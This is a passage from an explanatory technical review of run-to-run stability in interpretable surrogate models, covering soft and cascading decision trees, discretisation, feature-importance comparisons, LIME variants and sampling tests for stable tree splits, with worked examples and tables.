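| CartPole | Cascading, 2+2 | 96.6 ± 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.03 ± 0.10 | – |
| LunarLander | Soft, depth 4 | 85.4 ± 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 0.84 |
| LunarLander | Cascading, 2+2 | 88.2 ± 1.6 | 0.63 | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 0.98 |
| LunarLander | Cascading, 3+3 | 90.4 ± 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 0.86 |

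The soft trees for LunarLander have almost the same fidelity in every run, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, but the average distance between them is more than half the distance to a random tree. A larger spread in fidelity does not always come with a larger distance either. The 1+2 cascading trees for CartPole vary more in fidelity, by 1.1 points, but their average distance is only 0.07.

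Some of the distance between the LunarLander trees may reflect real differences in behaviour. Two trees with 85.4% fidelity could agree with each other on as few as about 71% of inputs. Ding and colleagues do not report how often the trees agreed, so it is unclear how much of the 0.50 distance comes from different functions and how much from similar functions written in different ways. Reversed signs could also account for some of it.

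The low distances on CartPole are probably due to the task. Ding and colleagues quote a simple rule for it: push right if $3\theta+\dot\theta>0$ and left otherwise, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ is how fast the angle changes. The rule uses a single weighted sum, so if the black box roughly follows it, the useful nodes in every tree should have similar weights. LunarLander needs several different sums, which leaves more room for runs to differ.

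#### Are cascading trees more stable?

In Ding and colleagues' table, both cascading trees have smaller distances than the soft tree on CartPole, so they are more stable there. On LunarLander, both have larger distances, 0.63 and 0.53 compared with 0.50. The table's caption calls cascading trees "generally more stable", but the main text more accurately describes the two types as similar overall and cascading trees as better on CartPole.

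The size of the trees complicates the comparison. The more vectors a tree has, the more likely it is that one of them happens to be close to any given vector. This probably explains why the distance to random trees falls from 1.01 for the 2+2 cascading trees to 0.83 for the larger 3+3 trees. Dividing the distance between imitators by the distance to random trees partly corrects for this:

| Task | Tree | Distance relative to random trees |
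|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Soft, depth 3 | 23% |
| CartPole | Cascading, 1+2 | 7% |
| CartPole | Cascading, 2+2 | 18% |
| LunarLander | Soft, depth 4 | 54% |
| LunarLander | Cascading, 2+2 | 62% |
| LunarLander | Cascading, 3+3 | 64% |

On this scale, the larger cascading trees for LunarLander are no more stable than the smaller ones, and the soft trees are the most stable of the three. But the differences are small, five runs per setting give only ten pairs, and Ding and colleagues do not report the spread of the distances between imitators. These figures therefore do not establish that either type of tree is more stable on LunarLander.

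#### The distance to the heuristic tree

On LunarLander, the imitators are closer to one another than to the tree they imitate (0.50 versus 0.84 for soft trees). Similar weights across runs therefore don't guarantee that those weights resemble the original's. The runs share a depth, a dataset and a training method, any of which could push them towards the same wrong weights.

The distance to the heuristic tree is about as large as the distance to a random tree. For the 3+3 cascading trees it is slightly larger, at 0.86 compared with 0.83. This does not show that the imitators learned nothing about the heuristic tree's structure, because that tree may have a different number of nodes from the random trees, and some of its nodes may use only one or two features. A better baseline would be the distance between random trees and the heuristic tree, which Ding and colleagues do not report.

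The units of the features could also matter. The released training script subtracts each measurement's mean and divides by its standard deviation, while the heuristic controller uses the original values, so the same boundary has different weights in the two versions. Unless Ding and colleagues first converted the weights to common units, part of the distance to the heuristic tree is only a difference in units.

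#### More recent work

There seems to be little else to compare these results with. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no other study that repeatedly trained differentiable trees as global mimic models and measured how much the trees differed between runs. The 2026 paper on LIME and neural decision trees covers repeated runs, but for explanations of single predictions.

The closest result from that search is *Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM* (2025), which tests trees stored in a type of analogue memory whose thresholds vary from device to device. Soft trees kept their accuracy better than hard ones under this variation. This shows that a trained soft tree's predictions can be robust to small errors in its thresholds, but training the tree again could still produce quite different weights.

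### Discretisation

An analyst could avoid comparing weight vectors by turning each soft tree into a hard one and then counting matching nodes. Ding and colleagues use a method by Silva and colleagues (2019) for this, which treats each node separately:

1. Find the feature with the largest weight.
2. Set all other weights to zero.
3. Divide the bias by the remaining weight to get the threshold.
4. Send every input fully left or fully right.

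The paper refers to the largest weight, but the code compares absolute values. This is sensible because a weight of $-5$ matters more than a weight of 0.1.

Discretisation can turn a small difference between runs into a large one. Suppose one run gives a node the weights 0.36 for age, 0.34 for cholesterol and 0.30 for smoking, and another run swaps the first two. The weight vectors are only 0.04 apart, but after discretisation the node tests only age in the first run and only cholesterol in the second, so the distance between the vectors grows to 2.

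Which feature discretisation keeps also depends on the units. If a node adds 0.05 for each year of age and 0.4 for high cholesterol, discretisation keeps cholesterol. If the hospital records age in decades, the same node has a weight of 0.5 for age, so discretisation keeps age instead. Rescaling all features to the same spread, as Ding and colleagues' training script does, at least makes the choice independent of the units.

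A discretised tree can also behave differently from the soft tree it came from. The single-node majority vote has weights of 1 and a bias of $-1.5$. If discretisation keeps only age, the node sends a patient to the right only if the age feature is greater than 1.5. That feature is always 0 or 1, so the tree labels everyone low risk and its fidelity falls from 100% to 50%. Choosing a new threshold after dropping the other features would raise fidelity to 75%, the highest a tree with one split can reach here.

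Ding and colleagues' trees suffered similar losses. These are some of the fidelity figures in the patent application:

| Task | Tree | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Soft, depth 3 | 94.5 ± 0.1 | 50.0 ± 0.01 |
| CartPole | Cascading, 1+2 | 95.4 ± 1.1 | 83.8 ± 2.6 |
| CartPole | Cascading, 2+2 | 96.6 ± 0.9 | 81.9 ± 1.8 |
| LunarLander | Soft, depth 4 | 85.4 ± 0.4 | 54.8 ± 10.1 |
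| LunarLander | Soft, depth 7 | 88.9 ± 0.5 | 62.7 ± 2.8 |
| LunarLander | Cascading, 2+2 (first part only) | 88.2 ± 1.6 | 78.0 ± 2.4 |
| LunarLander | Cascading, 3+3 (first part only) | 90.4 ± 1.2 | 72.0 ± 1.2 |

The discretised soft trees for CartPole match the black box on only half the inputs. A tree that always pushes in the same direction would do as well if the black box pushed left half the time and right the other half. For the depth-4 soft trees on LunarLander, discretisation also raises the standard deviation of fidelity between runs from 0.4 to 10.1 percentage points.

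Cascading trees lose less when discretised, but the comparison favours them. On LunarLander, the application discretises only the feature learning tree and leaves the decision making tree soft. Even when both parts are discretised, as in the CartPole figures, the intermediate features are still weighted sums of the original ones, so the tree is more flexible and harder to read than a hard tree that tests one original feature per node.

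The size of the losses is somewhat uncertain because the released training script uses rescaled measurements, while the script that tests discretised trees loads the original ones. In the CartPole statistics included with the code, the pole's angle has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the original angles are roughly a hundred times smaller than the rescaled ones. A threshold that divides the rescaled angles well could put nearly all the original angles on the same side, which would produce fidelity close to 50%. However, the same script also tests the soft trees on the original measurements, and their published fidelity is high, so the published figures may come from another version of the code. Repeating the test with matching inputs would show how much of the loss is due to discretisation.

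Ding and colleagues also plotted the discretised trees from four runs of each setting and saw clear differences. One could compare these trees using the node-match score, but only after checking their fidelity. If a tree matches the black box's action only half the time in a two-action task, its nodes are poor evidence about the black box, even if every run produces the same nodes.

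## How explanations differ from run to run

Few users compare trees node by node. A doctor usually reads a short list of feature importances to see which features mattered for one patient, or for patients in general. Trees with quite different weights can give the same list, and similar trees can give different lists, so the analyst should measure the stability of the lists as well.

### Feature importance in a soft tree

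Ding and colleagues describe three ways to calculate local importance, that is, how much each feature counts in the prediction for one input $x$. Let $w_i$ be the weight vector of node $i$ on the input's most probable path, $c_i(x)$ the probability of the branch the path takes there, and $y$ the tree's output. The three formulas are

$$I_1(x)=\sum_i w_i,\qquad I_2(x)=\sum_i c_i(x)\,w_i,\qquad I_3(x)=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

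The first adds up the weight vectors on the path. The second gives more weight to nodes where the tree is more confident about the branch, because an input close to a node's boundary could easily have gone the other way, making that node a less reliable reason for the prediction. The third is the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when each feature changes slightly.

Take the non-smoker over 50 with high cholesterol from the soft tree example. The root has weights of 2 for age, 1.5 for cholesterol and 1 for smoking, and sends this patient right with a probability of 0.82. Suppose the second node has weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the same features and sends the patient right with a probability of 0.90. Suppose also that only the leaf at the end of this path predicts "high risk", so the tree's output is the path probability.

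| Formula | Age | Cholesterol | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 2.50 | 2.50 | **3.00** |
| Sum weighted by probability | 2.09 | 2.13 | **2.62** |
| Gradient | **0.31** | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The first two formulas rank smoking first, but the gradient ranks age first. This is because the gradient of a path probability multiplies each node's weights by $1-c_i$, apart from a factor common to all nodes. This multiplier is 0.18 for the root and 0.10 for the second node, so the less certain node counts more. The second formula instead gives more weight to the more certain node. If a node sends an input right with a probability of 0.99, the second formula leaves its weights almost unchanged, while the gradient shrinks them almost to zero.

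The first two formulas also depend on how the tree is written down. Reversing the sign of the second node's weights and bias and swapping its branches leaves every prediction unchanged, as explained for the distance $D$. But the sum of weights becomes 1.5 for age, 0.5 for cholesterol and $-1$ for smoking. Two runs could therefore produce the same function but very different importances. The analyst can prevent this by adding a node's weights when the input goes right and subtracting them when it goes left. The gradient needs no correction because it depends only on the function the tree computes.

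For global importance, Ding and colleagues average the local importances over many inputs, such as every moment of one or more episodes. Positive and negative values can cancel, so a feature that matters a lot in both directions may appear unimportant. The average can also hide instability. Suppose one run explains patient A by age and patient B by cholesterol, and another run does the reverse. Both runs give the two features equal global importance, although their explanations differ for both patients. Comparing the runs on each input first and then averaging the similarities is therefore better.

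### Three trees on one recorded landing

Ding and colleagues applied these formulas to their three soft trees of depth 5 on LunarLander. The importances differed between the trees under every formula, although all three explained the same recorded landing.

Without the recording, the explanations would soon have been for different situations. Even the most accurate tree, at 97.93%, would match the controller for 100 steps in a row only about 12% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. Nobody could then tell how much of the difference in importance came from the trees and how much from the situations. Ding and colleagues' comparison of trees of different depths has this problem, because each tree steered its own landing from the same random seed.

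Recorded situations have a limitation too, because they include only those the controller gets into. A mimic tree that steers badly might spend most of its time in different ones. This hardly matters if the aim is to explain the controller.

The gradient does not depend on how a tree is written, so reversed nodes cannot cause the differences under the third formula. These differences do not necessarily mean that the trees behave very differently, because two trees can choose the same action almost everywhere but have different gradients if one has much sharper splits. It is also unclear which output Ding and colleagues differentiated, since the tree gives a probability for each of four actions. It cannot have been the answer stored in the most probable leaf, because that is a constant and its gradient is zero.

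They say that the second and third formulas give similar results because most probabilities on the path are close to 1. This is probably a slip, because probabilities close to 1 make the first and second formulas similar and the gradient small.

Ding and colleagues only plot the importances, so a reader cannot tell how often the trees agree on the most important measurement. They also use only three trees and one landing.

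The trees will sometimes choose different actions for the same situation, and their importances can then be expected to differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) exclude such cases by comparing explanations only where two models predict the same class. They trained sets of 100 neural networks, separately varying the starting weights, the order of the data and the dropout (randomly switching off units during training). On tabular data, different starting weights generally led to the least overlap between the most important features. On images, the effects of the three sources of randomness differed less. These networks were not mimic models, but soft trees also learn by gradient descent from random weights, so starting weights may well be the main cause of the differences between Ding and colleagues' trees.

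### Comparing two sets of importances

Suppose three runs give these importances for the same patient:

| | Age | Cholesterol | Smoking | Body weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Run 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Run 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Cosine similarity measures whether two importance vectors $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

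For runs 1 and 2, the numerator is $0.14+0.14+0.015+0.015=0.31$ and the denominator is 0.315, so the similarity is 0.98. Multiplying all the importances in one run by the same number does not change the similarity. This property is useful for soft trees because sharper splits make all the weights larger.

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the sizes and compares only the order. With $m$ features and no ties, it is

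$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s ranks in the two runs. Between runs 1 and 2, every feature moves by one place, so $\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 4}{4\times 15}=0.60$.

Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ most important features of each run. A common version is the Jaccard index, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two runs' sets of top features. For example, with $k=3$, the top features might be age, cholesterol and smoking in run 1, and cholesterol, age and body weight in run 2. The runs share two of four distinct features, so the index is 0.50.

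| Statistic | Runs 1 and 2 | Runs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Rank correlation | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Overlap, top 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Overlap, top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overlap, top 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Runs 1 and 2 are nearly identical by cosine similarity, but a doctor looking for the main reason would find age in run 1 and cholesterol in run 2. Runs 1 and 3 rank the features in the same order, so they match perfectly on the statistics that compare only order, even though age is slightly ahead in run 1 and has almost all the weight in run 3.

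Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found the first kind of disagreement in practice. SHAP scores each feature by its average contribution across many combinations of the other features, and it usually estimates this average from random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues repeated SHAP with five different samples and found that the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the importances could be small even when the top features changed. In one example, two runs gave different reasons for the same model's confident refusal of a loan to the same applicant. One run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main reasons, and the other gave savings, the status of the checking account and credit history.

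They also found that retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than drawing a new sample did on the two smaller datasets, which had fewer than 1,000 records each, while sampling caused more on the two larger ones, which had about 45,000 each. When data is scarce, a test that repeats the explanation without retraining the model can therefore miss much of the variation.

The choice of statistic should depend on what people read. If a letter to a patient gives three reasons, the overlap of the top three is the most relevant. If a chart shows all the importances as bars, cosine similarity is closer to what the reader sees. Reporting both takes little work, and the overlap is worth computing for several values of $k$, because a near tie between third and fourth place can by itself lower the top-3 overlap.

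Hwang and colleagues rank features by absolute size, as is usual, so the rankings don't reflect sign. If smoking raises the predicted risk in one run and lowers it by the same amount in another, its rank does not change, but cosine similarity falls.

The three statistics also have different chance levels. Two random rankings have a rank correlation of zero on average. With eight features, two random top-3 lists share 1.1 features on average. Cosine similarity averages zero if positive and negative values are equally likely, but about 0.75 if the importances are random numbers between 0 and 1. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence of stability when importances cannot be negative.

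For Ding and colleagues' test, one could compute these statistics for each of the three pairs of trees at every moment of the landing, then average them over time. The averages would show whether the trees at least agreed on the main measurement most of the time.

### Surrogates for single predictions

Researchers more often score repeated runs for LIME, which fits a small mimic model around one prediction. To explain a patient's result, LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and has the black box label them. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to these copies, giving more weight to those closer to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the explanation. Each run draws new copies, so the coefficients can change even when the patient and the black box stay the same.

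*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares three kinds of local surrogate: a linear model, an ordinary greedy tree and a neural decision tree. To build the neural tree, the method fits a greedy tree, replaces its hard splits with smooth ones and adjusts them all together by gradient descent. The black box is a neural network with four hidden layers, and the comparison covers eight tabular datasets. For each input, the experiment draws several sets of altered copies, fits a surrogate to each set and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of explanations. A dataset's score is the average over its inputs.

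Of the 24 stability scores, 21 are above 0.95. The three lower ones all belong to the neural tree, and the lowest is 0.816, for images of handwritten digits. These are the scores for four of the datasets, with fidelity measured by $R^2$ on the altered copies:

| Dataset | Stability: linear | Stability: greedy tree | Stability: neural tree | Fidelity: linear | Fidelity: greedy tree | Fidelity: neural tree |
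|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The paper gives the range of its stability score as 0 to 1, but that range holds only if no importance is negative. Linear coefficients can be negative, while importances from a greedy tree normally cannot, so a greedy tree may reach a given score by chance more easily than a linear model.

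Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Tilia*, also replace LIME's linear model with a greedy tree, choosing a depth between 2 and 10 by cross-validation. They explained predictions of random forests on eight tabular datasets, with five random seeds. To compare linear coefficients with tree importances, they binned each feature as strongly positive, weakly positive, zero, weakly negative or strongly negative. They then calculated the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between runs, so lower values mean more stability.

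On the iris dataset, the tree's distance was zero for all three classes, so every run gave the same binned explanation. The distance for LIME's linear model was between 0.01 and 0.13. At the other extreme, on a dataset with 100 features, the distance was 0.51 for the tree and 0.55 for the linear model. If the distance compares bins feature by feature, 0.51 means that about two thirds of the features were in the same bin in two typical runs.

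The tree was more stable than the linear model in 11 of 20 comparisons and less stable in seven. These comparisons provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would, because each covers one class and six of the eight datasets have only two classes, for which the results are often nearly identical. The binning may also favour the tree. The tree's importances for one class all have the same sign, so they fall into at most three bins, and features it never uses always fall into the zero bin. Linear coefficients are hardly ever exactly zero and can fall into any of the other four bins. Two unrelated trees would therefore tend to agree on more features by chance than two unrelated linear models would.

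*Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (Ranjbar and Safabakhsh, 2022) compares a linear surrogate with a decision tree by running each with 20 seeds and measuring the overlap between the sets of features it used. It counts only the largest coefficients for the linear model, but every feature with an importance above zero for the tree. On breast cancer data with 30 features, the tree's score rose as training samples were added, and the tree used 25 features on average. Two random sets of 25 features out of 30 have an expected overlap of about 0.71, compared with 0.25 for two random sets of 12, roughly the number used for the linear model. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh recognise that the number of features affects the score and do not declare either surrogate more stable. Comparing the same number of top features from each would have been fairer.

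Scores from different papers are also hard to combine. DLIME is a variant of LIME that uses real records from a cluster of similar cases instead of randomly generated ones, so repeated runs should give identical explanations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* reports a perfect stability score of 1.000 for DLIME on all eight datasets, but Li and colleagues report distances of 0.51 to 0.69, among the worst in their comparison. They do not explain this variation, and the two papers probably implemented DLIME differently.

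None of these figures carries over to a tree that mimics the whole black box. A local surrogate only has to describe the black box near one input, where it may be much simpler than it is overall.

### Stability without fidelity

On the California housing data, LIME's linear explanations are almost the same in every run, with a stability of 0.999. But their fidelity is only 0.297, so they miss most of how the black box's predictions vary around each house. The neural tree's stability is slightly lower, at 0.973, but its fidelity is 0.960. A linear model can change in only a few ways when it is fitted to a new sample, even where the black box is far from linear, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* attributes many near-perfect stability scores to this inflexibility.

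This explanation fits the California data well, but more flexible surrogates are not always less stable. On the diabetes data, the neural tree has the highest fidelity of the three surrogates and is almost as stable as the linear model. Li and colleagues also found mixed results when they replaced the linear model with a tree. On one dataset, fidelity rose from 0.49 to 0.70 but the explanations became less stable, with the distance rising from 0.28 to 0.41. On the dataset with 100 features, fidelity rose from 0.38 to 0.75 and stability improved slightly. BayLIME, a variant with a Bayesian linear model, is less flexible than the neural tree but also less stable on seven of the eight datasets in the 2026 comparison.

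The same paper suggests that slightly lower stability can be an advantage, because more varied explanations increase the chance of finding a very faithful one. That could help an analyst who runs the method many times and compares the fidelity of each result, but not a user who sees a single run and cannot tell whether it is one of the better ones.

The least flexible surrogate is a constant model. Suppose a mimic model of the majority vote labels every patient "low risk", whatever the black box does. Every run produces the same single-leaf tree, the same predictions, and the same explanation, that no feature matters. The procedure is perfectly stable by these measures, but its fidelity is 50%. The explanation is also false, because each of the three features decides the result for half the patients. A black box that gave every patient the opposite label would get the same explanation, so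 the explanation carries no information about the black box.

Cosine similarity is undefined for the constant model, whose importances are all zero, but a nearly constant model can score well. LIME's usual linear model includes a penalty on large coefficients. As the penalty grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero, the predictions approach a constant and $R^2$ approaches zero. But the coefficients' proportions hardly change from run to run, because each coefficient becomes proportional to the covariance between its feature and the black box's output, which varies little between large samples. Since cosine similarity does not depend on the length of a vector, the stability score can stay close to 1 while the surrogate explains almost none of the black box's behaviour.

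An analyst who compares surrogates should therefore set a minimum fidelity in advance, exclude the surrogates that fall below it, and rank the rest by stability. On the California data, a minimum $R^2$ of 0.8 would exclude the linear model despite its stability of 0.999. The greedy tree would then rank first, with a stability of 0.999 and a fidelity of 0.890.

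## How to make mimic trees more stable, and what it costs

When repeated runs produce different trees, drawing more artificial inputs can make the trees more stable. The black box can label as many as the analyst wants, so the main limit is computing time. But any fixed number will be more than needed at nodes where one split is clearly best and too small at nodes where two splits are almost equally good. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker therefore use a statistical test at every node to decide how many inputs to draw.

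### The split test

Their algorithm grows a tree from the top, as CART does, but accepts a split only if another pseudo-sample would probably lead to the same choice:

1. Draw a first pseudo-sample of inputs that belong to the node and have the black box label them.
2. Find the candidate split with the lowest Gini impurity.
3. Compare it with each rival split, and estimate the chance that a new pseudo-sample of the same size would reverse their order.
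4. Add up these chances over all the rivals.
5. If the total is below a chosen tolerance, such as 10%, accept the split. Otherwise, draw more inputs and go back to step 2.
6. If the number of inputs reaches a cap, accept whichever split is best at that point.

Like Bastani and colleagues, they draw new inputs inside each node, so the lower nodes do not run short of data.

Step 3 relies on the fact that the gap in impurity between two splits is approximately normally distributed in large samples. Let $\hat\delta$ be the observed gap, $n$ the number of inputs and $s^2/n$ the variance of the gap. The gap in a new pseudo-sample has the same variance, so the difference between the two gaps has variance $2s^2/n$. The estimated chance of a reversal is then

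$$P\left(Z > \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|\hat\delta|}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With a single rival and a tolerance of $\alpha$, the split passes if

$$|\hat\delta| > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

Here $Z_\alpha$ is the value that $Z$ exceeds with probability $\alpha$, which is 1.28 for a tolerance of 10% and 1.645 for 5%.

The inequality in the preprint looks wrong. Its left side is the best split's impurity minus the rival's, which is negative, and its right side is positive, so every sample would pass the test. Stating the condition in terms of the size of the gap, as above, fixes this. The preprint's variance formula also seems to lack a division by the share of inputs in each branch, so anyone implementing the test should rederive the variance or estimate it by resampling the pseudo-sample.

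In the earlier example with 100 patients, the impurity was 0.30 after splitting on age and about 0.317 after splitting on cholesterol. If age and cholesterol are independent among the high-risk patients and among the low-risk patients, $s$ is about 0.64. The chance that cholesterol would give the better split in another sample of 100 patients is then about 43%. With 5,000 artificial patients and the same gap in impurity, the chance falls to 9.7%.

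Suppose that at 5,000 patients there is also a 2% chance that smoking would overtake age and a 0.5% chance that body weight would. The total is 12.2%, which is still above a tolerance of 10%. To choose the next sample size, the algorithm uses

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the current total. This gives about 6,100 patients. If the gaps stay the same, the total then falls to about 9% and the algorithm splits on age.

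The total is an upper limit, because a new sample could put several rivals ahead of age at once and would then be counted several times. With hundreds of candidate splits, the total could be far too high. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker keep it manageable by dropping rivals that are clearly worse and by taking split thresholds from the real records.

The tolerance applies to each split separately, so a six-layer tree with 31 splits could still change in most runs. To keep the whole tree's risk at 10%, the analyst could allow each split a risk of only $0.1/31$, or about 0.3%. That would take roughly 4.5 times as many inputs per split.

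The test needs fewer labels at easy nodes, but it has no other advantage over drawing a very large sample. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker expect that their baseline, which draws one pseudo-sample at the root, would behave similarly if it had at least as many inputs at every node as the test uses.

How the analyst draws the inputs may also affect stability. In the journal version of the work, the researchers ran an experiment on two simulated black boxes, with 100 repetitions for each and a new set of 1,000 records in every repetition. They either fitted an ordinary CART tree to these records, labelled by the black box, or used the records to start their own algorithm, which generates more inputs by adding random noise. Their algorithm produced fewer distinct trees and higher fidelity. They attribute this to the added noise, but their algorithm also used more inputs, so the experiment does not separate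 the two effects.

### The depression-screening tree

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker had depression questionnaire data on 836 patients and let the test use up to 500,000 artificial patients per split, or about 600 for every real one. A tree with 31 splits could therefore need 15.5 million labels. One tree structure appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions, and the next two most common appeared in five and four.

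Even 500,000 artificial patients were sometimes too few to identify the best split. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker suggest that, with 88 questions and several answers to each, the top splits may have been too similar to tell apart. At nodes where the algorithm reached the cap, it used the best split so far, and another run might choose a different one. The 86 repetitions are therefore better evidence of this tree's stability than the test's tolerance is.

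It is also unclear whether those repetitions used the same forest as the published screening tool. The appendix describes a forest trained on 500 of the patients, but the table for the published tree starts with all 836.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker mention an option that needs less computation, which is to choose a shorter list of candidate splits in advance. For example, psychiatrists could select 20 questions they consider suitable for screening. Fewer candidates would mean fewer near ties, but part of the stability would come from the psychiatrists' selection. That is fine for a screening tool but a drawback if the tree is supposed to show which questions the forest relies on.

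More inputs do not make the tree harder to read, and fidelity stayed about the same as the cap rose. The drawback of making trees more stable this way is therefore almost entirely the extra computing time, at least when the trees are small and the black box runs quickly.

### A version for any mimic model

The split test works only for models that grow one split at a time. Zhou, Xu and Hooker compare whole models instead, so their method also works for other kinds of mimic model. It appeared in *Machine Learning* in 2024. The steps are similar:

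1. Produce many candidate models, for example by growing 100 trees from 100 different pseudo-samples.
2. Group the candidates by structure, ignoring thresholds in the case of trees.
3. Draw a new pseudo-sample of size $n$ and keep the candidate with the lowest average loss in each group.
4. Take the best of these and estimate, for each rival structure, the chance that another pseudo-sample would put the rival ahead.
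5. If these chances add up to more than the tolerance, increase $n$ and start again with new candidates, up to a maximum sample size.

If $d$ is the gap in average loss between the best model and one rival, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in loss from one input to the next, the required sample size is

$$n' > \frac{2Z_\alpha^2 s^2}{d^2}$$

With a tolerance of 5% and $s = 0.3$:

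| Gap in loss $d$ | Artificial inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 4,900 |
| 0.001 | about 487,000 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

The analyst can also solve the formula for the smallest gap that a given number of labeled inputs can resolve. With 100,000 inputs and the same $s$, this gap is about 0.0022. If two trees differ by less than that, the analyst should ask whether the difference matters in practice before collecting more labels.

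The formula is somewhat conservative. If the true gap is exactly 0.01, a run with 4,900 inputs picks the worse tree only about 1% of the time. The test requires more inputs than it would if the true gap were known, because the observed gap may be larger.

#### Exact ties

If two models have exactly the same average loss but err on different inputs, their observed gap will rarely be zero, so the formula will still give a sample size. But a larger sample will not bring the procedure closer to an answer, because the observed gap shrinks along with the noise. In each round, the formula typically gives about 12 times the current sample size. Each check also has about a 2% chance that the gap looks large enough by luck. If that happens, the procedure stops, and either model is equally likely to be chosen as the better one.

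The one-split trees for the majority vote tie in this way. The twelve equivalent trees are a more extreme case because their losses are the same on every input, so $d$ and $s$ are both zero and the formula is undefined.

An analyst can solve the second problem by merging equivalent models before running the test. Zhou, Xu and Hooker do this for mathematical formulas, using software to recognise that $x+1$ and $x+2-1$ are the same. They do not do it for trees, so two trees that make the same splits in a different order still count as different models. The equivalence test described earlier would put all twelve majority-vote trees into one group, so the analyst would not need to choose between them.

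### Experiments with trees, rule lists and formulas

Zhou, Xu and Hooker tested the method on random forests for two datasets, one from breast screening with 961 patients and one on breast cancer with 569. They mimicked each forest with three kinds of model:

- decision trees with at most three levels of splits
- falling rule lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules that start with the patients at highest risk
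- symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data

In one rule list, the first rule covers patients aged at least 60 whose tumour has an ill-defined margin, and puts their risk of malignancy at 90%. Patients who match none of the list's three rules have a risk of about 6%.

The table shows how often the most common structure appeared in 100 runs, first with 1,000 artificial inputs and then with the test, which could draw up to 100,000:

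| Dataset | Mimic model | 1,000 inputs | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Decision tree | 44% | 100% |
| Breast screening | Falling rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Breast screening | Symbolic regression | 66% | 83% |
| Breast cancer | Decision tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | Falling rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | Symbolic regression | 48% | 95% |

Stability improved in all six cases, but the runs in the right column not only used the test but could also use a hundred times as many inputs. A column with 100,000 inputs and no test would have shown how much the test itself contributes. Zhou, Xu and Hooker also don't report fidelity figures for these models.

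The most common structure at 1,000 inputs is not always the most common with more data. Among the breast-screening rule lists, the most common list at 1,000 inputs fell from 21% of runs to 1% with the test, while the list that had ranked third rose from 19% to 94%. An analyst who runs a small-sample procedure many times and publishes the most frequent result may therefore be publishing the wrong one.

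#### Some of the different trees were the same

The four most common breast-screening trees at 1,000 inputs (44%, 20%, 18% and 9%) contain only yes/no questions, so they have no thresholds. The first and third trees both split first on whether the tumour has an irregular shape and whether its margin is circumscribed, but in the opposite order. Their third split is the same and applies to the same patients, so the two trees sort patients into identical groups. The second and fourth trees also form the same groups as each other.

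When trees are compared by the groups they produce rather than by their structure, the most common result appeared in 62% of runs and the next in 29%. These two results differ only in which question about age is applied to one subgroup of patients. The 44% figure therefore understates the procedure's stability.

A likely reason for the 100% in the table is that, with larger samples, the greedy algorithm that generates the candidates put irregular shape at the root every time. The test itself probably did not produce the 100%, because two trees that form the same groups have almost the same loss.

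The same thing affects the comparison with the older split test. On the breast-screening data, Zhou, Xu and Hooker found that the split test produced one structure in 80% of runs and another in 20%, and they regard their own method as more consistent. But those two structures also differ only in the order of the first two questions, so all 100 runs produced the same groups.

The difference looks real on the breast cancer data, where the most common tree from the split test appeared in 14% of runs, compared with 94% for the general method. Zhou, Xu and Hooker suspect that the split test does worse because each split depends on the ones above it. Several features in this dataset, such as the radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, also measure nearly the same thing, which makes near ties likely.

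However, the 14% is surprisingly low. In experiments on this dataset, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker got the same tree in 69 of 100 runs, even though their trees were larger and every threshold had to match. They used a higher cap, a different forest and a different amount of noise in the artificial records. A method's stability figure is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used.

#### Depth

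Deeper trees are much harder to stabilise. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker allowed seven levels of splits on the breast cancer data, the test seemed to add no stability. Many candidates performed about equally well, and the test needed more inputs than the cap allowed.

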